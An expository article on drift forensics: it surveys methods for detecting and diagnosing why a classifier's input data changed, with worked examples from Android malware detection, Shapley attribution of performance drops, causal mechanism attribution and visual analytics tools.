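# Drift forensics: finding out why a classifier's data changed

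## Background: drift, its detection and its diagnosis

Drift forensics is the study, after the fact, of why a classifier got worse. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, scans into diseased or healthy, or phone apps into malicious or benign. Engineers build one by giving a learning algorithm past examples with their correct categories, or labels. The algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match those labels as closely as possible. If the inputs the finished classifier receives later differ from the examples in a way that matters, its answers get worse even though the program hasn't changed. The analyst has the old data, the new data and the true labels for both, and tries to find out what changed and which change made the answers worse.

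### Measuring the loss

To measure how a classifier's performance changes over time, researchers train it on data from one period and test it on data from a later one. They usually score the test data month by month, so the results form a curve. TESSERACT, a 2019 study of Android malware classifiers by Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues, showed that results come out too high when the split between training and test data ignores time.

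Suppose 1,000 apps arrive in a month, 100 of them malicious, and the classifier flags 90 apps, of which 72 are malicious. Its precision, the share of flagged apps that are malicious, is 72/90, or 0.80. Its recall, the share of malicious apps that it flags, is 72/100, or 0.72. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 0.76 here. Accuracy is higher, at 95.4%, because it also counts the 882 benign apps that the classifier correctly left unflagged. A program that never flagged anything would still reach 90% accuracy with a recall of zero, which is why malware studies mostly report F1.

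### Covariate shift and conditional shift

Let X be a classifier's input, a list of measured features, and Y its label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every combination of input and label. Drift, also called distribution shift, is any change in P(X,Y) over time. Since P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X), drift must involve a change in the mix of inputs, P(X), in the relation of label to input, P(Y|X), or in both.

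In covariate shift, only the mix of inputs changes. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that learned to detect cars from pictures taken on sunny days and then has to work in rain and snow. What counts as a car is the same as before, so a perfect rule for recognising cars would still be perfect. But training minimises the average error on the training pictures, and if none of them show rain, it does not penalise a rule that fails in rain. The program can therefore have this weakness from the start, and the shift exposes it.

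Conditional shift is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the same input now calls for a different answer. Barboza and colleagues mention patients who develop resistance to a drug. The same dose no longer has the effect it had a year ago, so a classifier that predicts recovery from dose is now wrong even on inputs it has handled many times. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) add in their survey, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, that conditional shift can happen whether or not P(X) changes.

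The literature has no standard terms for the kinds of drift, so readers have to check how each paper uses them. Many authors call conditional shift "real" drift and covariate shift "virtual" drift. Some use "concept drift" only for conditional shift, while papers on malware tend to use it for any kind of drift. Barboza and colleagues use "distributional shift" only for conditional shift.

*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), a survey of methods for monitoring data streams, gives an equivalent definition that is useful in practice. It attaches to each data point its arrival time T. Drift exists exactly when data and time are statistically dependent or, less formally, when a data point helps one guess when it arrived. Conditional shift exists when the arrival time still carries information about the label once the input is known. The definition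 covers changes at any speed. A distribution can change overnight or over months, old and new distributions can coexist for a while, and an old one can return, as happens with the seasons.

### Malware classifiers and feature attribution

Much of the evidence about causes comes from Android malware, where large dated collections exist and attackers have a strong incentive to change their programs. A common design is Drebin, from 2014, which *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) describes as a linear support vector machine on binary features. Drebin inspects an app's files without running them and checks for a very long list of features, such as a request for permission to read contacts, a certain system call, or a certain web address in the code. It records each feature as one if present and zero if absent. Training gives every feature a weight. To classify an app,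 Drebin adds the weights of the features that are present to a constant, and labels the app malware if the total is above zero.

Researchers call the benign apps goodware. They sort the malicious ones into families, groups of programs that share code or behaviour. Family names usually come from antivirus labels. Airpush, for instance, is named after an advertising library that malicious apps have misused to push fraudulent advertisements.

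With a model this simple, one can say exactly why it flagged an app. A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. In a linear model with yes/no features, the contribution is the feature's weight times its value, so a feature contributes its weight if present and nothing if absent. For example, an app might have three features, with invented weights: permission to send text messages (+1.2), the address of an advertising server (+0.9) and an icon in the app menu (−0.4). Adding a constant of −1.0 gives a total of +0.7, so the app counts as malware, mostly because of the text-message permission.

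*Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers* (Chow, Kan and colleagues, 2023) uses this calculation under its usual name, Gradient × Input. The gradient of a linear score is its weights. Neural networks have no fixed weight for each feature, so researchers use more elaborate methods for them, such as integrated gradients, which gives the same result as Gradient × Input on a linear support vector machine.

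The average attribution of a feature over a group of apps equals the feature's weight times the share of those apps that have it. If the classifier stays the same, a rising average therefore means only that the feature has become more common. If someone retrained the classifier in between, the weight may have changed too. An attribution describes the classifier and not the malware, so a large one may or may not point to anything an attacker did. For example, the address of a harmless advertising service can carry a large weight because it happened to occur in many malicious apps from the training period.

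### What a drift detector returns

Drift detection means deciding whether and when the data changed. Error-based detectors compare each of the classifier's predictions with the true label and raise an alarm when the error rate rises significantly. They need a steady supply of true labels, which in malware work come from human analysts or from a sandbox (an isolated machine that runs the program and records its behaviour).

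Distribution-based detectors measure how far new inputs lie from old ones, without using labels. Hinder and colleagues divide the procedure into four stages: the detector takes a window of old data and a window of new data, summarises each (for example, as a histogram), computes a distance between the summaries, and converts that distance into a standard scale such as a p-value.

For a single yes/no feature, the total variation distance, one of the usual measures, is the difference between the two proportions. If 20% of last year's apps and 35% of this month's ask for some permission, the distance is 0.15. Whether that deserves an alarm depends on the amount of data. A gap of that size could well be chance if each window holds 40 apps, but almost certainly not if each holds 4,000. Hinder and colleagues point out that no detector can find every drift from a finite sample, because the change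 can always be smaller than the noise. They therefore concentrate on limiting false alarms.

Under one formal definition, a drift detector is a function that maps dated data to 0 or 1. Real tools often print the distance too, and the window that triggered the alarm gives a rough date for the drift.

### Why an alarm is not a diagnosis

Inputs can shift without making a classifier less accurate. In a linear classifier, a feature with a weight of zero can go from rare to universal, which changes P(X) considerably but leaves every score the same. Tripathi, Gomes and Botacin illustrate the general case in *Towards Explainable Drift Detection and Early Retrain in ML-based Malware Detection Pipelines*, drawing apps as points on a plane and the classifier as a line between malware and goodware. If the malware moves parallel to the line, its characteristics change but every prediction is still right.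 A distribution-based detector would flag this change, while an error-based one would not. Someone concerned only with accuracy might prefer the error-based detector, but it would miss a change in what attackers are doing.

Conversely, accuracy can collapse while P(X) stays the same. *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals* (2025) includes an artificial experiment in which two groups of points exchange labels and no point moves. A detector that examines only inputs cannot detect this change, however much data it receives. The disagreement between the models from before and after the swap was about 0.5, enough to declare the old model obsolete. The average position of each class also changed, from (0.5, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.5) for one class and from (0.5, 0.8) to (0.2, 0.5) for the other. Anyone looking only at those averages would think the points had moved, because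 relabelling and movement can change the averages in the same way. Telling which had happened required a further analysis of how points would have to change to cross from one class to the other.

A fall in the score is just as ambiguous. In the earlier month with 100 malicious apps, recall was 0.72. If a new family adds another 100 apps and the classifier misses them all, it still catches 72, but now out of 200, and recall drops to 0.36. Recall also drops to 0.36 if no new family arrives but the old ones change their code until the classifier catches only 36 apps in 100. The remedy is examples of the new family in the first case, and fresh examples of families already in the training data in the second.

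Tripathi and colleagues list further reasons why an error-based alarm leaves the cause open. The classifier may have been trained on too few examples, so that its decision boundary was wrong from the start and it misclassifies later apps of a familiar kind. A short run of chance errors inside the window can also set off an alarm without any drift. Most error-based detectors pool the classes and do not report whether the errors come from malware or goodware. When one class is rare, the classifier can misclassify every example of it and barely change the overall error rate.

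Knowing whether a shift is covariate or conditional does not settle its cause. Barboza and colleagues discuss a hospital where severely ill patients are both more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover, and where nobody records severity. In an invented example, the treatment raises the chance of recovery by ten points for everyone, from 80% to 90% in mild cases and from 30% to 40% in severe ones, and doctors treat a fifth of the mild cases and four fifths of the severe. If half of all patients are severely ill, 50% of treated patients recover. If the share of severe cases later falls to a fifth, 65% do. P(recovery | treated) has risen by fifteen points because fewer patients are severely ill, although the treatment's effect has not changed.

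For a classifier whose only feature is the treatment, this is conditional shift. If the hospital had also recorded severity, the same event would be covariate shift, because the chance of recovery given treatment and severity did not change. The type of shift therefore depends on which features are recorded as well as on what happened. Similarly, a new malware family with unfamiliar permissions and addresses changes P(X). If its apps have the same binary feature values as some group of goodware, it mainly changes P(Y|X), because inputs that used to be goodware are now often malware.

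### The order of the questions

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer group the work on drift by the question it answers: whether and when the data changed, how much, where, and what exactly happened. "Where" means a region of the data, the particular inputs that are new or have disappeared. The last question is why the change happened, and the answer often lies outside the data. Drift diagnosis covers the questions of where, what and why.

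Locating a change is already hard. In the published version of the survey, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) tested three localisation methods on a very simple drift, in which a square of evenly scattered points shifts along its diagonal, with some irrelevant features added. They scored how well each method separated the points affected by the drift from the rest, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. One method did barely better than guessing, and another seldom reached 0.6. The best, a random forest (a collection of decision trees), did well when the drift ran along the recorded features, but its performance fell steeply when they rotated the data so that the change lay in combinations of features. A single artificial dataset cannot show which method is best for real use, but poor results on such an easy case are not encouraging.

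Explaining why data changed is a different kind of task from describing what changed. Tripathi and colleagues mention an earlier system that found the permission to send text messages becoming rarer in Android malware. This describes what changed. The reason was that the official app store had stopped accepting apps with that permission, and the data's binary features don't record store policy. A practitioner interviewed by Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) for *Diagnosing Concept Drift with Visual Analytics* had spent time on a failing video model before finding that someone had turned the camera to a new angle. The model was fine, but the camera needed fixing. A root cause here is the event or process, in the world or in the handling of the data, without which the loss of performance would not have occurred.

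Drift detection has a large literature, but there is less research on explaining drift. Hinder and colleagues judged that much of the work on explanation was "still very basic". Two years after the survey's first version, Komnick, Lammers and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift*, still called such research limited, and work on causal explanations very limited. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer also co-wrote that paper, so it is more an update of their earlier view than an independent opinion. Others make similar points. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Is It Overkill?*, wrote that the main causes of drift in malware were not yet well understood, and Barboza and colleagues (2026) complain that existing categories give little insight into which kind of drift occurred. All of these papers introduce something new, which gives the researchers a reason to describe the field as empty.

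Research on diagnosing drift has grown. In *DREAM*, He, Lei and colleagues (2024) objected that earlier malware research had concentrated on finding drifting samples and left the rest to experts, and they built a system that explains drift in terms of program behaviour. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) uses readable rules to describe changes within a family. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) lists several such methods side by side. Most of them explain why a given program looks new or how a given family changed. Fewer people have worked on measuring how much of a classifier's lost accuracy each change accounts for.

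### Working after the fact

This kind of analysis is usually called "post-hoc", and it has several advantages over monitoring a live stream. The labels, including family names, are available, so the analyst can count the classifier's misses by family and month. The analyst can also see the whole period at once, and can distinguish a family that appeared in month 31 and stayed for two years from one that came and went. The analyst can retrain as often as the computing budget allows, adding one family to the training data or leaving out another. It is also possible to build an oracle classifier, a comparison model that is allowed to train on data from the test period. No deployed classifier could have had that data, and the oracle is meant to show how much of the loss was avoidable with it.

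Retraining with and without a family tests what the classifier lacked, but the analyst cannot rerun events to test whether that family would have spread if the app store had kept its old rules.

The most obvious drawback of relying on labels is delay, since the classifier has already made its mistakes by the time they arrive. Labels are also expensive. The practitioners who spoke to Yang and colleagues wanted to know where their data had changed partly so that they could label less of it, and one of them estimated that retraining a whole model takes hundreds of hours of GPU time. Chow and colleagues could retrain freely because a linear support vector machine takes little compute to train, but they expect trouble with more complex models. They also needed a family label for every malicious app in every month. They consider such labels appropriate for forensics but scarce in real deployments.

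Any errors in the samples' dates and labels carry over into an analysis done after the fact. An apparent change in malware may therefore be a collection artefact, produced by how the samples were gathered, dated, labelled or processed. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a close analysis can help to expose such biases, which is plausible if the analyst is looking for them.

### Where the name comes from

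In a paper presented at a security workshop in Copenhagen in November 2023, Chow and colleagues placed their work in drift forensics, which they called a "newly established direction of post-hoc analysis of drifted data", and cited four earlier works as belonging to it. They proposed a procedure for finding which malware families and features account for a decline in a classifier's performance. In the Android dataset they examined, two families accounted for most of the decline.

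The four works differ in purpose. Jaka Demšar and Zoran Bosnić proposed in 2018 to detect drift by following a classifier's explanations over time, which is closer to live monitoring than to forensics. Yang and colleagues present DriftVis, a visual tool for analysts who watch a data stream. *Temporal Analysis of Distribution Shifts in Malware Classification for Digital Forensics* (Zola, Bruse and Galar, 2023) sets out a three-step examination of model failures on Windows malware, and Chow and colleagues say they build on this one. So the field was mainly a new label for research that had developed separately and did not always examine drift after the fact.

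The remaining work concerns poisoning attacks, in which someone slips corrupted examples into the training data so that the finished model gives wrong answers of the attacker's choosing. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) works backwards from a successful attack. It sorts the training examples into clusters and removes those that did not contribute to the attack, round after round, until the responsible examples remain. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to models that many participants train jointly, where the aim is to find the participants who poisoned the model.

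Investigating data poisoning, like drift forensics, means looking for a root cause after the damage is done. But the cause is in the training data, and the later inputs need not have changed, so a poisoned model can fail on its first day. The two kinds of investigation overlap when a classifier is regularly retrained on incoming data, because corrupted examples can arrive along with ordinary ones, and a decline that looks like drift may be the result of a deliberate attack.

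## Theory: dividing a performance drop among its causes

Several changes may have contributed to a drop in a classifier's performance. Researchers have proposed methods that divide the drop into parts, one for each change. These methods all compare the classifier's actual performance with its performance on hypothetical data in which only some of the changes have happened.

### One loss, two possible causes

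In a hypothetical example, all malware belongs to one of two families, A and B. A detector catches 95% of the apps in family A and 40% of those in family B. Family A makes up 90% of the malware, so overall recall is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.895.

Suppose family B spreads until both families are equally common. The detector's recall on each family stays the same, but its overall recall falls to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.675. Suppose instead that the mix stays the same and family A's developers rewrite their code, so that the detector catches only about 70.6% of it. Overall recall is then 0.9 × 0.706 + 0.1 × 0.40, which is also about 0.675. An analyst needs family labels to tell the two cases apart.

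Family labels are not enough if both changes happen together. Suppose the mix becomes 50/50 and recall on family A falls to 0.70. Overall recall then drops from 0.895 to 0.55, a loss of 0.345. To find the part due to the mix, the analyst can recalculate overall recall with the new mix and each family's old recall. This gives 0.675, so the mix accounts for 0.22. But the analyst could equally well lower family A's recall first, which gives 0.67, and then change the mix, which gives 0.55. In this order the mix accounts for only 0.12.

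The answer depends on the order because the two changes overlap. Worse detection of family A does less harm when family A is rarer. Alone, the new mix would have lowered performance by 0.22 and the new code by 0.225, a total of 0.445, but together they lowered it by 0.345. The difference of 0.10 is the fall in family A's share (0.4) times the fall in recall on it (0.25). Nothing in the data justifies assigning this overlap to one change rather than the other.

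### The Shapley value

The usual solution is to average each change's contribution over all orders. Lloyd Shapley proposed this in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, and the average is now called the Shapley value. Here the players are the changes. The mix gets (0.22 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.17 and the lower recall on family A gets (0.125 + 0.225) / 2 = 0.175, which splits the overlap equally between them.

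Three changes can be added in six orders, and ten changes in about 3.6 million. The calculation doesn't have to go through every order, because the effect of adding a change depends only on which others are already in place, and ten changes form only 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. Each further change doubles the number of combinations, so researchers use approximations when there are many changes.

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, used the Shapley value to explain changes in data. They list four properties that make it attractive. The shares add up to the total. A change that makes no difference in any combination gets zero, and two changes that always make the same difference get equal shares. If an analyst adds two measures together, the shares add up too. The Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties. Shares can also be negative,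 when a change improved matters and so hid part of the damage done by others. (Developers also use Shapley values to divide a single prediction among a classifier's input features, which is a different task.)

A share of 0.17 is an average over hypothetical sequences of events, and it does not predict what a repair would achieve. If the old mix returned and nothing else changed, recall would rise from 0.55 to 0.67, a gain of 0.12. If the detector regained its old recall on family A instead, the gain would be 0.125. The best repair may even concern something with no share in the loss. Recall on family B was 0.40 throughout, so it contributed nothing to the loss, but if engineers raised it to 0.90 by adding examples of family B to the training data, overall recall would reach 0.80.

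### Covariate and conditional parts

An analyst without family labels can still divide the loss between covariate shift and conditional shift. Score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let R_old(x) be the classifier's average error on inputs of kind x under the old relation of label to input, and R_new(x) its average error on the same inputs under the new relation. The increase in error then has two parts:

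- covariate part: the average of R_old over the new inputs, minus its average over the old inputs
- conditional part: the average of R_new − R_old over the new inputs

This split uses a fixed order, inputs first and labels second, so the conditional part includes all of the overlap. It also needs R_old(x) for every input in the new data. If some kind of app never occurred in the old data, nobody can know how often such apps used to be malicious, and any value for R_old(x) is a guess based on whatever model is used to estimate it.

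In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) deal with this by comparing old and new labels only on inputs that are reasonably common in both periods. They define a shared distribution, in which an input with frequency p(x) in the old data and q(x) in the new gets a weight proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). The weight is zero if either frequency is zero. To estimate it, they train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and give the most weight to the inputs it classifies least confidently.

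The increase in error now has three parts. The first is the change in error from the old inputs to the shared ones under the old relation, which is large if the new data contain more of the cases that were always difficult. The second, the conditional part, is the change in error from the old relation to the new one on the shared inputs. The third is the change in error from the shared inputs to the new ones under the new relation, which is large if the classifier does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

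The method also works with other descriptions of the data in place of the inputs, including labels such as malware family. In the two-family example, the shared distribution is 79% family A and 21% family B. The two parts for the mix are 0.058 and 0.088, together 0.146, and the part for changes within families is 0.199. That makes four defensible divisions of the same loss:

| Method | Change in the mix | Lower recall on family A |
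|---|---|---|
| Change the mix first | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| Lower the recall first | 0.120 | 0.225 |
| Shapley value | 0.170 | 0.175 |
| Shared distribution (Cai and colleagues) | 0.146 | 0.199 |

The rewritten apps of family A may change the inputs, the relation between input and label, or both, depending on whether goodware already had their new features, so the last column is not the same as conditional shift.

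If the old data had contained no family B, the shared distribution would consist of family A alone. All the poor results on family B would go into the last part, and one could not ask whether the family had become harder to detect, since there would be no earlier samples to compare. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division is invalid if old and new inputs have nothing in common, because there is then no shared distribution. They also point out that their method needs a measure that averages the errors on single examples. Recall meets this requirement if only the malicious apps are considered, but F1 does not.

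The researchers tested the method on shifts they had built themselves. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict whether people in West Virginia had a job, using census data that left out education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method assigned 6.29 points of the drop to the conditional part, with a standard error of about one point, and 0.78 and 1.35 points to the two parts for inputs. When the researchers added education and trained a new model, still only on West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%. So a large conditional part can mean that a variable is missing, and the remedy may be to record it.

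In another experiment, the training data contained nobody over 25. The method correctly attributed 17.21 points of the performance drop to rare and unseen inputs and almost nothing to the other two causes.

How a performance drop divides between inputs and the conditional part can depend on how the classifier represents the data. Cai and colleagues compared two neural networks that classify land use from satellite images, both trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. They described each image by the network's own internal features. For an ordinary network, inputs accounted for 7.44 points of the drop and the conditional part for roughly zero. The other network was trained to favour features that look alike in old and new images. Its total drop was about the same, but inputs accounted for only 1.74 points and the conditional part for 5.29. The images were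 the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the networks' features.

### Attribution to causal mechanisms

Two or three parts are often too few. A hospital whose classifier has got worse would like to know whether its patients are older, or whether a laboratory now measures something differently. Budhathoki and colleagues divide a change among individual variables. They start from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the one directly causes the other. The direct causes of a variable are its parents. Given the graph, the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable:

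P(X_1, …, X_n) = P(X_1 | parents of X_1) × … × P(X_n | parents of X_n)

Each factor is a causal mechanism. If age affects blood pressure, for example, one of the mechanisms is P(blood pressure | age). When a hospital's patients get older, their average blood pressure rises, but only P(age) changes, and the mechanism for blood pressure stays the same. Comparing the variables one by one would show changes in both age and blood pressure.

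To calculate the shares, the analyst estimates every mechanism twice, once from the old data and once from the new. The analyst then replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones, one at a time, and records how much each replacement changes the quantity of interest. Averaging each mechanism's effect over all possible orders gives its Shapley value. The method assumes that the arrows stay the same and that each mechanism can change without the others. Two samples always differ a little by chance, so even an unchanged mechanism would get a small share. The researchers therefore test each mechanism for change before calculating the shares. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) still uses this method as background.

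Budhathoki and colleagues applied the method to 30,718 records from a 1994 US census dataset to explain why more men than women had incomes above $50,000. In their graph, education affects occupation and income, and occupation affects income. The method attributed nearly all of the difference to P(occupation | education), the mechanism for occupation, and almost none to education. However, the data record only the level of education, not the subject. If men and women choose different subjects, and those subjects lead to different jobs, the effect appears in the mechanism for occupation. The researchers discuss this possibility and recommend a study with more detailed data.

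A small change in the data can hurt a classifier's performance more than a large one. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) therefore divide the change in performance instead of the change in the data. They keep the classifier fixed and estimate its average error under each hypothetical combination of old and new mechanisms. No real data come from such a combination, so they reweight the old examples. If a certain age is twice as common in the new data, each patient of that age in the old data counts double. This again requires overlap, because reweighting can't make up for kinds of patients missing from the old data.

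The researchers tried this on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the American Midwest and tested on hospitals in the South. They removed older patients from the training data so they knew one cause in advance. The model's Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, got worse by 0.0366, and the method assigned 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. After they added older patients to the training data, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. The method had identified the cause they introduced, and the two percentages differ, as one would expect if a cause's share of the drop doesn't predict how much fixing it will help. Nobody knows the true causes of the rest of the gap, so this experiment can't show whether the other shares are right.

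#### The graph and what it leaves out

How the drop is divided depends on the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a program predicts Y as half of X and is scored by squared error. If Y causes X and the average of Y rises from 0 to 2, the average error increases by 1, and all of the increase is due to the mechanism for Y. If X causes Y and the average of X rises from 0 to 2, the error also increases by 1, but all of the increase is due to the mechanism for X. Observational data usually don't reveal the direction of an arrow, so someone who knows the subject has to draw it.

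The direction of the arrow between input and label is not always obvious. For a set of tissue images, Zhang and colleagues drew it from image to label, because pathologists look at the image and then write the label. For malware it arguably runs the other way, because someone sets out to write a malicious program and then chooses its permissions. In a simulation where only the relation of label to input changed, the method attributed the whole loss to that change when given the correct graph, but divided the loss between two mechanisms when the arrow was reversed.

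Hidden variables cause similar errors. In the hospital example, nobody records how ill the patients are. The share of severe cases fell from a half to a fifth, while the treatment and the doctors' rule for giving it stayed the same. Overall recovery rose from 60% to 73.2%. If the graph includes severity, all 13.2 points are attributed to the change in P(severity). Without severity, the analyst sees only that fewer patients receive the treatment (32% instead of 50%) and that both treated and untreated patients recover more often. The Shapley value then attributes about 3 points to the lower treatment rate and 10 to better recovery, although neither mechanism has changed. Zhang and colleagues assume that the data include every variable in the system, which is rarely true of hospitals and even more rarely of malware, because malware writers deliberately hide their plans.

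### Causal system maps

The graphs so far describe patients or census respondents, but a classifier's inputs also pass through software before reaching it. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes including that software in the graph. A causal arrow connects two steps of a program if one computes its output from the other's, and engineers can find these arrows by reading the code. The map also has nodes for settings and conditions that affect a step, such as the version of the model or how fresh a data table is.

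Their example is a company that predicts which customers are about to leave and offers them promotions. Suppose an alert shows that the ranking of promotions has shifted. The analyst starts with a coarse map that has one node for each subsystem's output, and calculates each node's share of the shift, for instance with the method of Budhathoki and colleagues. If the features that describe customer activity account for most of the shift, the analyst opens a detailed map of the pipeline that produces them. The analyst could stop searching if the node "parsing errors" had a large share in that map.

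If the shift was already present in the data entering the pipeline, the analyst consults a map of outside factors. For example, a decline in service quality might explain why customers are less active. If no known outside factor explains the shift, the procedure ends with "cannot determine". The cause may then be an undetected internal fault or something missing from the map, such as a newly released product feature.

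This comes closer to a root cause than the earlier methods, since someone can look up a failed parsing job and repair it. But Leest and colleagues present a design and a research agenda, without experiments. Their design also requires records that trace each observation from its source to the final decision, and they describe tracing in that detail as an open problem.

### Testing for badly affected subgroups

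All these methods explain a change in average performance, which can hide larger changes within groups. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, imagine a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital, with an accuracy of 85% in one hospital and 83% in another. Even if the two-point gap doesn't matter overall, accuracy could have collapsed for some group of patients. Their method, SHIFT, uses a series of yes/no tests instead of estimating each cause's share of the drop. These tests need less data and no detailed causal graph.

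Before the analysis, an expert sets two thresholds: the smallest subgroup worth worrying about, such as 5% of the patients, and the smallest fall in accuracy worth acting on. SHIFT then tests whether covariate shift has lowered accuracy by more than the accuracy threshold in any subgroup of at least the minimum size. A separate test does the same for conditional shift, called outcome shift in the paper.

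There are too many possible subgroups to test them all, so the procedure uses one part of the data to find a candidate subgroup and the rest to test it. In the test for outcome shift, it trains models on the first part to estimate the classifier's error on each kind of input before and after the shift. The inputs whose estimated error rose by more than the threshold form the candidate subgroup. The procedure then measures how much accuracy fell for that subgroup on the remaining data. If both steps used the same data, the search would pick out a subgroup whose accuracy had fallen by chance, and that same fall would then count as evidence. The test for covariate shift works the same way but needs a more complicated search.

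If a test finds a badly affected subgroup, SHIFT looks for the variables that explain it. For each variable or group of variables, it calculates what would have happened if the shift had involved only that variable or group. For covariate shift, the variable gets its new distribution while the other variables keep their old relation to it. For outcome shift, the new probability of the label may depend only on that variable and the old probability. If this restricted shift leaves a large unexplained performance drop in some subgroup, SHIFT rejects the variable. Otherwise, it flags the variable as a candidate explanation.

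A variable therefore becomes a candidate when the test fails to rule it out. With little data, the test can rule out few variables, so the list of candidates grows. Singh and colleagues accept this and argue that a list that is too long may be better than one that omits the true explanation. If that explanation is among the options tested, a test at the usual 5% level should wrongly rule it out at most 5% of the time, given enough data.

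In one simulation, the relation between input and label changed only in a subgroup of 7.8% of the data, and overall accuracy fell by half a percentage point. SHIFT detected the problem in 56% of the runs, compared with 26% and 6% for two standard tests. When the inputs shifted instead, SHIFT detected it in 94% of the runs, compared with 0% and 46% for the same tests. It was less good at finding the subgroup's boundaries, with an accuracy of 73.7% in the first simulation and 41.9% in the second. Another simulation shifted two variables, one of which had almost no influence on the label. SHIFT flagged only the influential one, while three comparison methods flagged both.

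Another example is a neural network that predicts who has public health insurance, trained on 3,166 people in Nebraska and applied to 12,000 in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points overall and by 19.4 points in a subgroup that made up about half of the Louisiana data. Of five groups of variables, the demographic group could explain the drop for both kinds of shift.

They then updated the model for that subgroup alone, using only its old predictions and the demographic variables, and compared this with retraining it for everyone. They measured the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random insured person above a random uninsured one; guessing gives 50%. The original model scored 69.2%, full retraining 73.0% and the targeted update 74.8%. The confidence intervals of the two updates overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the targeted update is better. Full retraining seemed to harm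 one subgroup, where its AUC was 41.8% against 66.4% for the targeted update, but the intervals there are very wide.

### From a component to an event

None of these calculations identifies the root cause by itself. In the two-family example, the change in the mix has a Shapley share of 0.17 whatever caused it. Family B's developers may have found a new way to spread their apps, or the police may have arrested the people behind family A. Or the company that supplies the samples may have added a source that is rich in family B, which would make the change a collection artefact. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about customer data, where a real decline in activity and a failed database join can produce the same shift in the recorded features.

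One event can also cause several components of a drop. Suppose an app store bans a permission that family A relies on. Some of the family's authors give up, which changes the mix, and the rest rewrite their code, which lowers recall. The ban is then the root cause of the entire loss of 0.345, but the Shapley value divides that loss almost equally between the two changes. The assumption that mechanisms change independently does not hold here.

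Singh and colleagues traced one component of a performance drop to its source. They took a model that predicts unplanned readmissions and moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall and by 15.4 points in a subgroup containing 41.8% of the new patients. SHIFT's top candidate for both kinds of shift was the number of emergency department visits. The researchers suspected that this variable had a different meaning in each hospital, and they found that it had been extracted differently from the two hospitals' records. After they corrected the extraction, the test for covariate shift no longer found a significant fall in any subgroup.

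In an appendix, the researchers give another reason to expect the result: patients of safety-net hospitals go to the emergency department for very different reasons from patients of academic hospitals. SHIFT's output fits both explanations, and they found the mismatch in the data only by checking the extraction procedure.

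## Visual inspection by analysts

Visual tools plot old and new data so that a person can see where they differ. The person may also know things that aren't in the data, which helps when a calculation has found a change but not its cause. Yang and colleagues designed DriftVis for this purpose after two months of weekly discussions with four practitioners. One of them had seen a quality-control program reject good motherboards because a new batch had a different height. The monitoring services the practitioners knew raised alarms but didn't let them explore where the data had changed.

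### Measuring drift within clusters

DriftVis first calculates a drift degree, a number that rises as the new data move away from the training data. It uses the energy distance, which needs no labels. For a group X of old points and a group Y of new ones, the formula is:

d(X,Y) = (2A − B − C) / 2A

A is the average distance between a point in X and a point in Y. B is the average distance between two points in X, and C is the same for Y. Both B and C include each point's zero distance to itself. If the groups are identical, A, B and C are equal and d is 0. If the groups are very far apart compared with the spread within each group, d is close to 1.

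This distance can cause false alarms when applied to a whole dataset. Suppose the training data cover a year in which half the days are at 0 °C and half at 20 °C, and the new data cover a summer month with every day at 20 °C. Then A = 10, B = 10 and C = 0, so d = 0.5. The training data include plenty of days like these, and the distance is large only because the new data include no winter days.

DriftVis therefore compares new points only with similar training points. It sorts the data into clusters with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a dataset as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds, each with its own centre and spread. If new points fit none of the clouds well, DriftVis provisionally assigns them to the most likely one. Once there are enough of them (by default, half as many as in an average cluster), it forms a new cluster. The drift degree is a weighted sum over the clusters:

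D_t = Σ_i (share of new points in cluster i) × d(old points in cluster i, new points in cluster i)

In the temperature example, all the new points belong to the warm cluster, where old and new are the same, so D_t = 0. A cluster without training points counts as a distance of 1. If 80% of the new points lay in a familiar cluster at a distance of 0.05 and the other 20% formed a new cluster, D_t would be 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24.

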